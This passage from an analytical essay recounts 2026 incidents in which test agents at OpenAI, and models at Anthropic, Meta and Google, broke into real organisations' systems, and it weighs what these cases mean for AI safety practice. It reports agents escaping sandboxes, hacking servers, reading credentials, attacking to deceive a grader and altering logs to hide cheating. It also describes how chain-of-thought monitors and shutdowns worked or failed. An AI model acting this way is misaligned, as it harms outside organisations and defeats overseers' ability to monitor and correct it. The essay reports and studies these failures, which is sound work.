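| 4–8 July | The agents' activity puts an internal service out of action | OpenAI opens a security investigation, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are safe |
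| 19–20 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI's security staff | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | The two companies investigate together |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first signs and the decision to stop the tests. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did and had already reported it to the police. OpenAI says its own alert revealed that its agents were to blame, which conflicts with the account in California's complaint.

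OpenAI asked METR and another independent organisation, Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face said in July that it had found no tampering with the AI models it hosts for the public.

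OpenAI already had automated monitors that read agents' chains of thought and could have prevented much of this. It used them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold.

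Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees told top executives they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary by New York Times reporters who saw the emails. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

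Without the full emails, outsiders can't tell how specific the warning was, and large companies receive many warnings that come to nothing. The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because by then staff had an alert and knew what had caused it. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It had the evidence but had not brought it together, like the doctors who could have combined the infant sleep studies in the 1970s.

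### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI's investigation also found a possible cause in how it had trained the main model involved. In one training run, agents increasingly tampered with their surroundings when the intended tools were missing or broken, and they sometimes received high scores for work done this way. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward.

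Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during the run. OpenAI says only that training may have contributed to the attack, and nobody has shown how much it contributed.

The test made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198.

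According to METR and Redwood, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could deceive it. Early reports said the agents did it to steal answers, but METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way of producing answers. Some agents had read a paper describing the test and expected the grader to check how they had found each answer as well as whether it was right. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were found, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

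Højmark and colleagues measured a similar tendency in o3 to try to satisfy the grader. This also fits Russell's account of how designs go wrong, because the score counted only solved tasks, even though everyone at OpenAI knew that breaking into another company's servers was unacceptable.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It put its largest planned training run on hold and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the company's new rules. Monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff would have to stop the run unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

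These monitors depend on honest chains of thought. Fortune notes that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that a model's written reasoning does not always match its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

On 20 September another agent, which was supposed to practise searching a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI explained afterwards that its safety case, a written argument that the run was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The same assumption had failed in July.

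Monitoring worked much better this time and flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The August rule had given staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements since July were not enough.

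OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In two months the company had gone from taking weeks to notice an escape to taking minutes, but it still could not reliably stop one.

### Similar failures at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the internet connection open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Anthropic had believed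 that the tests were offline, and the models had been told the same. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

At first Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", reasoning that the models had mistaken real targets for part of an exercise. Some weeks later it withdrew much of this explanation in a longer assessment. Its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Closer study also suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the worst incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, stopping only when the evidence left no doubt.

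Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It also reported that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and that it could not find a single cause in its training. In a simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

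On 5 August Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during a test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cites reports that Irregular had failed to block internet access in this case too. Anthropic and Meta are competitors with different engineers, but their errors were correlated because both relied on Irregular for testing.

OpenAI's failure occurred because its agents broke through a barrier, while the models from Anthropic and Meta used a connection that people had left open, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic both made the error of removing a model's usual safeguards for the tests and then not watching the tests closely.

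One firm's openness can also help another. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on testing with an open connection. But companies do not always volunteer such information. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Google knew in July of three cases in which its models had entered real companies' systems, and disclosed them in September only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the models had done no harm and had stopped once they recognised that a company was real.

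### Difficulty, carelessness or a successful correction

Some people who know this work think the problem is simply hard. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped before and that the company always tried to close the gaps, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal". Jackson and Ford (2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*) argue that nobody responsible for advanced AI, including the companies and safety researchers, is prepared for it.

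If they are right, the competence argument's second premise, that only gross mistakes could cause a catastrophe, is false. The September escape supports this view, because it happened when OpenAI had every reason to be careful and had spent weeks strengthening its controls. Anthropic's failure to find the problem before release also supports it.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer Cal Newport calls the company's experiments "reckless" and compares them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will last long enough to win a contest. He thinks such harms are entirely avoidable and that the companies take these risks because they believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to superintelligence.

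Several specialists support part of his case. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited nuclear plant systems and once worked as an OpenAI contractor, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one was not truly sealed. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised to learn that OpenAI had only just begun to monitor agents' whole sequences of actions, a practice he thinks should be standard.

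Carelessness explains the July attack better than the difficulty of preventing it does, since OpenAI's existing monitors could have caught it. That supports LeCun and Pinker's second premise, because it suggests that ordinary care would have been enough to prevent the attack. But it weakens their third premise, that very skilled people do not make gross mistakes. LeCun could reply that people who run such tests unmonitored are not really competent. In that case, we can recognise competence only after seeing whether things go wrong, and the ability to build the world's most powerful models is no evidence of it.

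The most favourable reading for the developers is that the process of correcting errors worked. The harm was limited, OpenAI let outsiders study about 1,300 of its agents' transcripts, and several companies changed their practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and releasing others more slowly, though neither was stopping. This supports the version of the argument that relies on developers correcting their mistakes. Doctors rarely investigated their own mistakes so quickly or published so much about them.

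However, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI was lucky that its agents attacked another AI company and not ordinary people. OpenAI also disclosed the incident voluntarily. According to Booth, the laws in California and New York require companies to report such an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

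The correction also depended on people being able to see what the agents were doing and switch them off. METR and Redwood found that the agents had put a lot of effort into altering the records of their actions to hide their cheating from the grader. The secrets the agents read in OpenAI's systems included credentials for its security monitoring tool. There is no sign that the agents used these credentials to avoid detection, and OpenAI's staff were able to stop the tests when they finally decided to.
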